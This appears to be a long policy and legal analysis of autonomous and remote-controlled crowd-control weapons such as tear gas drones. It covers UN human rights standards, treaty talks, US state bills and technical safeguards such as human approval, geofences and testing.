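Suppose that 5,000 people are marching past a government building and six of them throw stones at a police line. The UN Human Rights Committee, 18 independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, addresses such cases in *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly*. The Committee presumes that an assembly is peaceful and tells police not to attribute isolated violence to everyone present. The six throwers lose the protection of the right of assembly but keep their other rights, including the right to life. The other 4,994 people keep all their rights, even if some of them are wearing helmets or gas masks.

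A detector that labels a whole crowd "violent" gives police little legal basis for force, because they have to know who is being violent and how far the violence has spread. The table applies the main legal tests to the stone throwers.

| Test | What police must show | The six stone throwers |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Domestic law allows this force for this purpose, in terms narrower than "all necessary force" | Police may stop an assault and arrest the people committing it |
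| Necessity | No milder step would work, and the force ends when the need ends | Officers may be able to raise shields, step back or make arrests. If the throwers stop, so must the force |
| Proportionality | The harm is not greater than the aim can justify | Force that could blind someone is hard to justify against stones that bounce off shields |
| Precaution | Commanders planned the operation to keep injuries to a minimum | Officers need shields and training, and the crowd needs a way out |
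| Last resort | Police tried non-violent means and gave a warning, unless either would clearly fail | Police should talk to the organisers and warn the throwers first |

Tear gas would be very hard to justify here. The Committee considers that wide-area weapons tend to have indiscriminate effects, and accepts them only as a last resort, after a verbal warning and enough time for people to leave. If the gas fills a circle with a radius of 10 metres in a crowd of two people per square metre, it reaches about 630 people. Even if all six throwers are inside the circle, 99 per cent of the people gassed have thrown nothing. A drone that drops gas between the crowd and its only exit also takes away people's chance to leave.

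The rules for firearms are stricter. Police may never use them simply to disperse people, and may fire only at a particular person when this is strictly necessary to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The Committee applies the same threshold to rubber-coated metal bullets. Under this test, police might be allowed to shoot someone about to drop a paving slab on an officer's head, but not someone throwing pebbles at a shield from 30 metres.

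Police may disperse the whole march only in exceptional cases, such as when it is no longer peaceful or there is clear evidence of imminent serious violence that targeted arrests could not prevent. Six people throwing objects would not justify dispersal, but several hundred might. The Committee's test is whether violence is "manifestly widespread", and it gives no number. The designers of an autonomous system would have to turn that phrase into a threshold, such as 2 or 10 per cent of the crowd, and no legal text supports one figure over another.

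The Committee adds that failing to notify the authorities of a protest is not in itself a ground for dispersing it. That counts against the pepper spray drone patented in Volgograd, which would look for unauthorised gatherings.

The UN Human Rights Office's *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) covers each type of weapon, with scenarios of lawful and unlawful use. The Committee cites it for the limit on rubber-coated bullets and for rules against using tear gas in confined spaces and against causing more than negligible injury to people resisting passively. A 200-gram grenade dropped from 30 metres could clearly cause more than negligible injury, so police should not drop one on people sitting in a road. States must also have their weapons independently tested, so a police force's own claim of accuracy, like the one in Chandigarh, is not enough.

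### If unrest becomes an armed conflict

A riot is not an armed conflict, however destructive it is. Within one country, an armed conflict generally requires intense or prolonged fighting and an armed group organised enough to sustain it. A government therefore cannot apply the laws of war just because a protest has turned violent. Sending soldiers instead of police doesn't change the rules either. The Committee thinks the military should not police assemblies, but if a government deploys soldiers in exceptional circumstances, it holds them to the same standards as police.

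Even when a country is at war, law enforcement rules govern the use of force at its peaceful assemblies. Civilians in the crowd lose their protection from lethal attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Throwing stones at police during a political protest would not normally count as direct participation. Anyone who attacks a gunman in the crowd must take precautions to protect the people around him.

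The law is less clear when a fighter joins a peaceful crowd. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019), a draft favoured capturing unarmed members of armed groups instead of killing them. Committee member Yuval Shany pointed out that it was uncertain whether an army could target an enemy commander speaking at a peaceful assembly, and he wanted the Committee not to address the question. The final text protects "civilians" and leaves the position of other people open.

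Governments can also dispute which rules apply. Israel treated the 2018 protests at the Gaza border, where it used tear gas drones, as part of its armed conflict with Hamas. A UN commission of inquiry considered them civilian demonstrations governed by law enforcement rules.

### Christof Heyns's reports

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, did much to bring autonomous weapons into this area of law. In 2013, as UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, he called on governments to declare moratoria on lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on rules for them. His 2014 report to the UN General Assembly extended the discussion to policing and less-lethal weapons. In their 2016 recommendations on managing protests, he and Maina Kiai, the special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that need no meaningful human control and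 to use remotely controlled force only with the greatest caution.

Heyns later joined the Human Rights Committee and led the drafting of General Comment 37. Its passage on autonomous weapons cites his 2016 report with Kiai, so the two documents are not independent authorities. But the comment has wider backing than a rapporteur's report, because the whole Committee adopted it after receiving 112 submissions from states and civil society organisations.

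### "Should", "shall" and "must"

The UN Human Rights Committee holds a state fully responsible for any remotely controlled weapon it uses during an assembly. It warns that these weapons may escalate tensions and says police should use them "only with great caution". A remotely operated tear gas drone is therefore not unlawful in itself, but each use must meet the ordinary legal tests for force. The Committee says that fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force on participants without meaningful human intervention after deployment "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly".

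The first draft of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37* used weaker wording. On 7 November 2019, Committee member Vasilka Sancin proposed changing "should never be used" to "shall never be used". In legal drafting, "should" usually expresses a recommendation and "shall" an obligation. Heyns said he was willing to make the change, and the Committee's record shows nobody defending "should". Another copy of the comment, apparently from before the final edit, has "shall". The official text has "must", which is at least as strong.

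Members were less certain about what they were banning. Gentian Zyberi said he was unsure which weapons currently counted as fully autonomous. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019) reports that members agreed such systems were not yet available but wanted to prohibit them in advance. Heyns thought drones might be tolerable in some situations, such as a hostage-taking, but mentioned strong opposition to dropping tear gas on assemblies from helicopters. The final text has no specific rule on gas dropped from the air.

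In March 2020, some speakers at a meeting with governments wanted to delete the sentence on autonomous weapons because the term had no agreed international definition. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee, States Discuss Revised Draft General Comment No. 37*, Heyns replied that the talks that had failed to define the term dealt with armed conflict. He also said that the Committee wished to flag the issue "rather than take a strong view", which is inconsistent with the wording "must never".

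The final ban covers only lethal force, whereas the 2019 draft covered "lethal or less-lethal force". It is not clear why the Committee narrowed it. On a plain reading, an autonomous drone that dropped tear gas would fall outside the ban, even though police are more likely to want one than an autonomous gun. A lawyer could argue that the ban still applies because a canister falling on someone's head can kill. Each drop would also have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and critics doubt a machine could judge that.

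"Meaningful human intervention" is also open to argument because the Committee did not define it. A government might claim that having an operator able to interrupt a drone's fire is enough. That claim would be weak if the operator had only a few seconds per alert and an overloaded radio link, but the text sets no minimum time and no maximum number of drones per operator.

### The legal weight of a general comment

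The Covenant binds the states that have ratified it, but a general comment gives the Committee's interpretation of the treaty and is not binding by itself. Heyns told governments that General Comment 37 would not create new law. Still, the International Court of Justice wrote in 2010 that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant. A government that sent a fully autonomous weapon against a protest could argue that the Committee was wrong, but it would be disagreeing with the body that monitors the treaty. When the United States ratified the Covenant, it declared that the treaty's rights are not directly enforceable in American courts.

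The United Kingdom and the United States also objected that a paragraph on wars of aggression in the draft of General Comment 36, on the right to life, exceeded the Committee's mandate, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018). The Committee kept the paragraph. A government that opposed the ban on autonomous weapons at protests could make a similar objection, but it would be weaker because the Covenant plainly covers the policing of assemblies.

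General Comment 36 also covers autonomous weapons, in both war and peace. The Committee says states should not develop or operate such weapons unless they have established that using them would respect the right to life and other international law. It also tells states not to use less-lethal weapons for crowd control when less harmful means would work.

At the 2018 meeting, members also discussed whether states at war should disclose their criteria for lethal attacks. Shany suggested that they should do so "where possible", but Mauro Politi warned that this would leave out weapons controlled by artificial intelligence. Shany then accepted the wording "should in general disclose". People at a protest have at least as strong a claim as people in a war to know what behaviour would make a machine target them.

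### Tear gas in policing and in war

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows states to use riot control agents such as tear gas for law enforcement, including domestic riot control, if the types and quantities suit that purpose. It bans their use as a method of warfare. The treaty defines riot control agents as chemicals that quickly irritate or disable people and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends.

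Soldiers may not use tear gas on an enemy, although police may use it on citizens. One reason for the military ban is that troops under attack cannot immediately tell tear gas from nerve gas and may retaliate with something deadly. Armies have also used tear gas to drive people out of shelter and into gunfire. These reasons for banning it in war do not show that it is safe to use on a crowd.

Ukraine has accused Russian forces of dropping tear gas grenades from drones into its trenches. In 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas, but did not say who had used it. Police who dropped the same type of grenade on rioters would not necessarily breach the convention.

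The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the types and quantities of riot-control gas but gives no figure in grams or canisters. Dropping six canisters over a large square would probably comply, although it could still violate human rights law. A fleet carrying enough gas to saturate a district for an hour would be harder to justify as riot control. The convention has no rule about who or what triggers the release, so it would not stop police from automating a gas drone. Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it.

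### The 2026 Review Conference

The only formal treaty talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. They met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements for an instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

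About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, Anews reports.

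Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The mandate commits states to drafting an instrument within two years. But the same consensus rule will apply in 2028, and the countries that opposed binding rules this time could oppose them again.

Even a binding instrument might not apply to the police. The new mandate centres on international humanitarian law. The conference's president told reporters that the talks would clarify which weapons countries can prohibit under that law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and similar disturbances. It also allows new protocols to set a different scope, so the members could include policing if they all agreed.

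Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, has repeatedly criticised international talks on autonomous weapons for neglecting human rights law. Article 36 (2019) noted that the guiding principles left this law out, although it is fundamental when states use weapons outside warfare. Article 36 (2024) objected that a draft treated human control as especially important for complying with the laws of war, as if it mattered less under other laws. Article 36 (2025) said the draft still did not engage strongly with weapons that target people, including the risk that biased design could lead to discrimination.

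The definition of autonomous weapons could also exclude drones that deliver tear gas. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, Japan supported adding "with lethal force" to the definition, and agreed with Britain that this would not limit it to weapons that cause death. Even so, a company could argue that a tear gas drone delivers less-lethal force and so falls outside the rules.

### Treaty proposals and objections

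Human Rights Watch proposes a treaty that would cover every autonomous weapon system, whether soldiers or police use it. States would have a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would also ban some systems and accept further obligations for the rest. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch explained the wide scope by saying that use of these weapons "will not be limited to war" and would extend to law enforcement and border control, Common Dreams reported.

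The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants a binding treaty. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the others, according to Anews. If the ban applied to protests, it would rule out autonomous weapons for crowd control, because their targets are people. But the Red Cross works mainly with the laws of war and has framed its proposal around them. A government could adopt the same rule for its own police without waiting for a treaty.

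The countries that opposed binding rules have given different reasons. The US government (2020) argued that autonomous functions can carry out a commander's intent more accurately and reliably. That is plausible for a weapon aimed at a radar or a missile, but in a crowd, greater accuracy and reliability would not help if the commander had wrongly decided that a peaceful march was violent. Israel asked the expert group for a qualifier to keep part of the draft from being read too broadly.

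Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. A similar argument about policing is partly persuasive, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already forbids police to kill marchers who threaten nobody, whatever weapon the police use. But the Covenant mainly governs what states do to people, and it does not clearly stop a company from making an autonomous crowd-control weapon or selling it abroad. A treaty banning production and sale could keep such weapons away from police forces that ignore human rights law.

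Including policing could make a treaty harder to agree on, because governments that resist limits on their armies may resist more if the limits also apply to their police. Campaigners have suggested moving the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed a resolution in October 2026 calling for an international instrument. The Assembly can decide by vote, and it could include human rights law from the start. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out.

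## Police and military rules for use, and limits built into the machines

The treaty talks in Geneva may never cover the police, so whether a police drone may carry tear gas over a march will depend mostly on domestic law. The United States has little such law. Ohio has banned lethal weapons on police drones, but many of the other limits are bills that have not passed, department policies or promises by manufacturers.

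### Dallas, Axon and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016, a gunman opened fire on police at the end of a march in Dallas against police shootings. He killed five officers and barricaded himself in a college building. After negotiations failed, officers fixed explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him by remote control and detonated the explosives. Har and Lauer (2022) report in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* that this was the first time police had killed a suspect with a robot. American police had not used a robot for lethal force again by the time the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, wrote its model rules for police robots.

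People made every decision in Dallas. The incident began at a protest, but the marchers had already fled when police used the robot, so the force was not against the protest. Such cases make it hard to write a rule that bans armed robots at protests but allows them in emergencies.

Axon, which makes the Taser, announced in June 2022 that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. A gunman had killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the week before. Axon's ethics board, which could advise the company but not stop it, had recently voted against even a small police trial of such drones. Axon paused the project within days, after a public backlash, but nine board members resigned anyway.

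In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots for deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and other options would not work. A police spokesman said the need for this would be "a rare and exceptional circumstance", according to The New Civil Rights Movement's *'ARE YOU KIDDING?!'*. The supervisors reversed the vote about a week later, after what Gizmodo called "fierce public backlash".

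San Francisco became the first city to ban police from using deadly force by robot. EFF, the digital-rights organisation, argues that other cities' bans should cover drones as well as robots, and less-lethal weapons as well as deadly ones. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, write that the city's police have since expanded their use of drones beyond what their written policy describes.

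### Ohio's ban on lethal weapons

Governor Mike DeWine signed Ohio's House Bill 251 in July 2026, according to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026). Since 6 October, the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.63* (2026) has barred law enforcement agencies from using or authorising a drone "armed with any lethal weapon".

The full act, the Ohio General Assembly's *Substitute House Bill Number 251*, does not define "lethal weapon". Guns and bombs clearly qualify. Tear gas probably does not, since its makers intend it to disperse people, although a canister that hits someone's head could kill them. A court would have to decide whether a weapon's intended effect or its possible effect makes it lethal. North Dakota left a similar gap in 2015, when its legislators narrowed a proposed ban on all police drone weapons to cover only lethal ones.

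Ohio's ban covers only aircraft, so police could still send in a ground robot with a bomb, as Dallas police did. The act also sets no penalty for arming a drone.

Its surveillance rules allow many flights over protests. Police may fly without a warrant to assess threats before a large event, or to observe from the air whatever is visible to the naked eye. They must record each surveillance flight's duration, path and "mission objectives", and these records are public unless an exemption applies. The Los Angeles database, by contrast, omits the reasons for flights. But a defendant cannot use the court process to obtain information about a drone's operational capabilities, which could make it harder to find out whether software followed the wrong person.

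### The Massachusetts bill

H.5444, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), is much broader. It covers ground robots and drones, whether they respond to commands or to sensor data, and counts chemical irritants and projectiles as weapons, as well as firearms. A remotely operated tear gas drone and a fully autonomous one would therefore both fall under it. Anyone who knowingly makes, sells, owns or operates an armed robot could go to prison for up to five years on a first offence.

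Under the bill, police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The second exception is narrower than Mondaq's summary of it, "emergency situations involving imminent threats". Police could blow open a door to reach a hostage, but they could not use a bomb to kill the hostage-taker, because that would not be for "the destruction of property". A department might still argue that the bomb was meant to destroy the wall beside him. The exception does not cover dropping gas on a crowd.

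The bill exempts the Massachusetts National Guard and the US Department of Defense entirely. The Guard is the force a governor would most likely call in if a protest overwhelmed the police, so its exemption could matter more than the police exceptions.

Anyone harmed by a violation could sue. Police would have to report each use of an armed robot to the state every quarter, but the state would publish the reports only once a year, by 31 March, so the public might not learn about a use in early January for almost 15 months.

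The House passed the bill on 20 May 2026 with one vote against. On 16 July, the Massachusetts Legislature still listed it with the Senate's budget committee. LegiScan's *Relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) showed no further action by 31 August, a month after formal sessions ended. Mondaq had suggested that the ban could pass within a larger economic development bill. The Senate passed that larger bill on 23 July, but Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) does not list armed robots among the bill's main measures. The ban seems to have stalled, although legislators can still pass bills in informal sessions if nobody objects.

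### New York City, Congress and a proposed moratorium

New York City Council member Jennifer Gutierrez proposed a bill in April 2026 to ban the city's police from using, or threatening to use, a robot armed with any weapon. The bill would also ban using robots in ways likely to injure people. Police policy in the city already forbids arming robots, so the bill would mainly make that harder to change. According to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*, the bill would not apply to drones, so it would ban a robot dog armed with pepper spray but not a drone armed with it. Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill* describes a similar proposal from 2021 that was only 15 lines long.

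In Congress, the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act (H.R. 3598) would set up an FAA trial of "non-lethal drones" for police. The National Police Association (2026), a police advocacy group that supports the bill, said the drones would carry only "nonlethal devices like cameras and sensors" and would go to high-risk situations. It also said that a 2018 law generally prohibits police from using drones in federally regulated airspace. However, over 1,000 agencies have received waivers to fly them.

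The 2018 law forbids anyone from flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" unless the FAA approves. Federal law defines such a weapon as something readily capable of causing death or serious injury, so it is unclear whether the ban covers pepper spray and Tasers. Police don't need a pilot programme to fly cameras, so the bill's supporters may want to test less-lethal weapons. If "nonlethal device" covers those weapons in the final text, the programme could lead to their use on drones.

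The Policing Project's model rules are stricter. They would bar police from using any robot to injure or physically threaten someone, with lethal or less-lethal weapons, until a task force had studied the matter. Police also could not use a robot to deliberately block someone's path, except during a search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. This second ban would cover a ground robot used to hold back a march.

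| Rule | Status | Less-lethal weapons | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio House Bill 251 | In force since October 2026 | Probably allowed | Ground robots, and no penalty for arming a drone |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Passed by the House, apparently stalled in the Senate | Banned | National Guard |
| New York City bill | Proposed | Banned on robots | Drones |
| Federal H.R. 3598 | In a House committee in April 2026 | May allow trials | Unclear meaning of "nonlethal" |
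| Policing Project's moratorium | Model for legislators | Banned pending study | No force until a legislature adopts it |

### Rules outside the United States

India, where police have used tear gas drones twice, does not seem to have a specific law on gas delivered from the air. Its general criminal procedure law, in force since 2024, lets magistrates and certain police officers order an unlawful assembly to disperse and lets them use force if people stay. If a magistrate calls in soldiers, they must use as little force as the task allows. India's Drone Rules of 2021 deal mainly with registration, pilots and airspace. Protesters therefore could not easily enforce in court the Chandigarh police's promise to drop gas only in exceptional cases.

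The European Union bars small drones in its lowest-risk category from dropping anything, but its main aviation safety regulation excludes police flights, so each member state sets its own limits. France allows police drones to film gatherings under certain conditions but bars them from recording sound or running facial recognition. These bans protect privacy, but the sound ban also means operators cannot hear whether people are chanting, screaming or shouting for a medic. Albania, which is outside the EU, lacked protocols for tear gas, according to its ombudsman.

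### What manufacturers have promised

In 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies signed an open letter pledging not to arm their robots. Boston Dynamics later testified in favour of the Massachusetts Senate's version of the robotics bill. Such pledges bind only the companies that make them, and other sellers already offer robots with flamethrowers. A pledge also cannot stop customers from adding weapons themselves, as the Dallas police did with a bomb-disposal robot.

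Pledges can also change. In June 2026, EFF reported on a podcast interview with Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, which supplies many American DFR programmes. Asked about limits on arming Skydio's drones, Bry said the company had led people to believe it would stop the military from arming them, and called the idea of writing such bans from a Silicon Valley office "ultimately misguided".

EFF takes this to mean that Skydio will not restrict what any customer does with its drones. That goes beyond what Bry said in the quoted passage, because he was asked about the military and did not mention the police. But EFF is right that if no law applies, a company's ethics may be all that keeps its drones unarmed.

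EFF wants laws to ban the use of drones and ground robots to inflict any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers, and to stop cities from buying armed models. It renewed its campaign after the November treaty talks. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) writes that many Americans are realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones. That is slightly overstated, since Ohio's ban on lethal weapons on drones had taken effect the month before, but it fairly describes the law on tear gas in most places.

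### The police case for an exception

Police who want to keep the option of arming robots usually cite the case of an active shooter. A robot can approach someone who would shoot any officer who came near, and it may be the only way to protect hostages or wounded people. Others would ban lethal weapons but allow less-lethal ones, because an officer at a safe distance could use an irritant instead of a gun. The Policing Project sets out both arguments, although it favours a moratorium. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill against armed robots that both chambers had passed unanimously. Mondaq reports that he thought the bill would rule out beneficial police uses.

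This is a serious argument when the threat is a lone gunman in a building, where the police know who he is and can keep others away, but it is much weaker for a crowd. A weapon that is safer than a bullet for its target can still injure the hundreds of people nearby. Officers at a protest also have options, such as stepping back, that would not work when a gunman is killing hostages.

Opponents worry that police will extend any exception to ordinary situations. In an earlier article, EFF described how police used devices that imitate phone masts, originally developed for foreign battlefields, to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. EFF also noted that New York paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to settle a lawsuit over police using a loud acoustic device against protesters. However, American police apparently did not repeat the Dallas robot bombing in the years that followed,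 which suggests that departments can treat lethal robots as exceptional. But less-lethal weapons spread more easily because each use seems less serious. Chandigarh, for example, adopted tear gas drones after seeing a neighbouring force use them.

A legislature could keep an emergency exception but exclude crowds from it. It could let police use an armed robot only against an identified person who is about to kill someone, with a senior officer's approval and no bystanders within range. Under this rule, police could probably have acted as they did in Dallas, but they could not have dropped gas on the march in Chandigarh, even though a few people there carried swords.

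### What American soldiers may do

Rules of engagement are an army's orders on when to use weapons. For missions inside the United States, federal forces instead follow standing rules for the use of force, set by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The published version dates from 2005. National Guard troops under a governor's command follow their state's rules. Federal law generally bars the regular military from policing civilians, unless the president invokes an exception such as the Insurrection Act.

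Under the standing rules, soldiers must try lesser means first where they reasonably can, and use no more force than the situation requires. They may use deadly force when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may also use it to protect certain property, such as assets vital to national security, so the rules permit deadly force more broadly than the UN Human Rights Committee's standard for assemblies. Soldiers on land generally may not fire warning shots, so an armed drone would have to warn people in some other way.

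The rules predate today's autonomous systems and do not deal with them specifically. The rules still apply to any weapon a soldier uses, so a commander could not avoid them by letting software fire the weapon. But they do not specify how accurate the software must be, or how much time a supervisor must have to stop it.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, addresses those questions more directly. It allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The main exemptions for autonomous systems cover attacks on objects, such as incoming missiles, so a drone that selected people to gas would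 need this approval even though gas is less-lethal.

A weapon that attacks only targets selected by an operator usually does not need it. Israeli-style tear gas drones would fall into this group, and so would a drone whose software tracks and aims at a marcher the operator has picked. The directive requires that armed uncrewed machines of this kind not select new targets by themselves if they lose their link to the operator.

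Both sets of rules could apply to a military autonomous weapon near a protest, but neither forbids one there or sets special conditions for crowds. The directive does not bind police departments or the border agency that flew drones over Los Angeles. The Pentagon can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, and can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

A Senate bill of June 2026 would put some of this into law. According to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the Pentagon would have to review lethal autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons before fielding them, and again after major changes to their AI. It would also have to keep detailed records of how they select targets, and could not use AI to monitor people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. These provisions would help investigators and protesters. But because the review would cover lethal weapons,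 tear gas drones might not be reviewed.

### Controls and the failures they address

Besides laws that forbid a use of force, limits can be built into the machine or into how police run an operation. Police already use some of these limits in other settings, and others are only proposals.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons at assemblies | Gas or projectiles hitting peaceful people | Proposed; no measured effect on injuries |
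| A person's approval of each use | False alarms that lead straight to force | Experiments on war tasks, none with armed drones over crowds |
| Audible warnings | People having no chance to leave | Police have used announcement drones, but with no published test of who could hear |
| Limits on place, time and height | Blocked exits, repeated gassing, falling objects | Used to keep taxis and drones out of areas; proposed for gas drones |
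| Stop command | Force continuing after the scene has changed | Common for flight, with no published test of armed drones over crowds |
| Crowd-realistic testing | Errors that appear only in dense crowds | Done for face recognition; proposed for weapons |
| Public flight logs | Hidden or misplaced use | In use in Los Angeles, with important details missing |
| Independent incident review | Repeated faults and wrongly assigned blame | Exists for some crashes; proposed for drone force |

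### Keeping weapons away from assemblies

A ban on armed drones at assemblies would prevent more kinds of failure than any other single rule. Software could still mistake a phone for a gun, but the drone could not fire. The ban would not stop surveillance, and an unarmed drone could still fall on someone. The ban could reduce the amount of gas dropped on people at the back of a crowd, but officers might throw more by hand, so the total might not fall.

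The law would have to define when an assembly begins and ends. Otherwise police could declare a march unlawful and then claim that the ban no longer applied. A workable rule could cover any place where a crowd remains, even if police have ordered it to leave.

Police could enforce such a ban physically by buying drones without release mechanisms. A software lock on a weapon would be weaker, because a supplier or police department could easily relax it. The Chinese manufacturer DJI relaxed its flight limits in January 2025, when it stopped automatically blocking its drones from many restricted areas in the United States and began showing pilots warnings instead. DJI could still have blocked the flights, but it chose to leave the decision to the pilot.

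### Warnings people can hear and act on

A drone loudspeaker that produces 110 decibels at one metre reaches only about 74 at 60 metres, because sound drops by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A chanting crowd can be louder than that. Flying the drone at 10 metres would raise the level to about 90 decibels but put it within easy reach of thrown objects. Several loudspeakers on the ground would probably work better, along with text on screens for people who are deaf or cannot hear over the noise.

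People also need time to leave. British guidance for sports grounds assumes that about 82 people a minute can pass through each metre of exit width on level ground. A crowd of 10,000 with exits totalling 10 metres would then need at least

10,000 ÷ (82 × 10) ≈ 12 minutes

and longer if people hesitate or police have closed a street. A rule that requires "a warning" but sets no minimum time would allow gas after 30 seconds, when only about 400 people could have left. Even a long warning does not make gas lawful if the crowd is mostly peaceful, as the previous section explained.

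### Limits on place, time and height

A geofence is a software boundary on a map. The drone checks its satellite-navigation position against the boundary and will not enter the area or, if it is armed, release anything inside it. Waymo did much the same when it kept its taxis out of downtown Los Angeles. Before a protest, commanders could draw boundaries around hospitals, first-aid posts and exits.

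Such a boundary, set 50 metres from a first-aid post, could prevent a canister from hitting the post, but a breeze of 3 metres per second would carry gas across that distance in 17 seconds. To keep the gas out, the boundary would have to extend much further upwind and change with the weather. Tall buildings can also shift the drone's estimated position by several metres.

Limits on time and quantity, such as a cap of six canisters per hour, address repeated exposure. The cap would have to apply to the area rather than to each drone, because otherwise police could exceed it by using six drones instead of one. Officers would also have to count canisters thrown by hand, which the drone's software cannot detect.

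Height limits involve an awkward trade-off. Without air resistance, a 200-gram grenade stays within the FAA's lower injury limit of about 15 joules only if it falls from no more than

h = 15 ÷ (0.2 × 9.81) ≈ 7.6 metres

But no height makes both the grenade and the drone safe. At 7.6 metres, thrown stones could hit the drone, and a 10-kilogram drone that fell would land with about 750 joules, 50 times the limit.

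A camera drone can avoid most of this danger by staying to one side of the crowd. If a drone loses power at 60 metres while flying at 10 metres per second, it travels about 35 metres forward before it lands, ignoring air resistance. Keeping it at least 60 metres to the side would leave a margin, unless it had a parachute and the wind carried it further. A tear gas drone usually cannot keep that distance, because it has to be above or close to the people it targets.

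### Approval and stop commands

If a person had to approve each use of force, a false alarm alone could not trigger it. Experiments on automation bias suggest that this check can fail, especially when the operator is unsure or has little time. It might help to have operators describe the scene before they see the system's recommendation, and to have the system cancel an approval after a few seconds, or as soon as the targeted person moves or the tracker loses them. Researchers have suggested the first measure, but there appears to be no published test of either with police and armed drones.

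A stop command may not reach a drone, so a safer design would release gas only while the drone receives a fresh permission signal, much as some industrial machines run only while a worker holds down a switch. Suppose the radio link is down 5 per cent of the time. A drone that releases gas unless told to stop would fail to receive about one stop command in 20 when the operator sends it, while a drone that needs permission would be late with about one intended release in 20. At a protest, a late release is usually less harmful than a failed stop, although the delay could matter if someone is under attack.

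The operator needs separate controls for locking the weapon and for sending the drone to a clear place, because a drone that landed automatically when its weapon was locked could hit people below. EFF and the Policing Project both warn that hackers could take over an armed robot, so both controls need encryption and proof of who sent the command. These measures reduce the risk, but some remains as long as the drone carries a weapon.

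### Testing with real crowds

A supplier can easily run too few tests. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 30 test drops without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten. To show that a weapon detector falsely flags fewer than one person in 10,000, testers would have to try it on about 30,000 people without a false alarm. Several frames of the same person would not count as independent trials.

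The face recognition trials in London and Cardiff show that testers can measure some errors among ordinary pedestrians. To test an armed drone, they could fill a square with volunteers carrying umbrellas, phones, banners and crutches, and have the drone drop harmless markers instead of gas. They should also test with denser crowds than police expect, since performance can collapse suddenly, as one robot planner's did in simulation. An independent laboratory should publish the results, including missed threats and false alarms, and repeat the test after major software changes.

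Even a very large trial would reveal little about how a frightened crowd would respond, because volunteers know that nobody will gas them and so are unlikely to panic or attack the drone. Good results would still justify more confidence in the detector and the release mechanism.

### Logs and independent review

Journalists used public flight logs to count the Los Angeles protest flights. Adding the reason for each flight to these logs, as Ohio now requires for surveillance, would help expose inappropriate use. Departments could withhold sensitive details for a short time but should publish them by a fixed date.

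Logs can help prevent harm only if somebody investigates them. Britain's air accident investigators have found the causes of several police drone crashes, which helps other forces avoid similar ones. But their job is aviation safety, so they do not decide whether police should have used force. A review of a gas drop would need expertise in both aviation safety and police use of force, and the power to demand records from the police and the manufacturer. Outside experts can do little without such powers, as Axon's ethics board shows.

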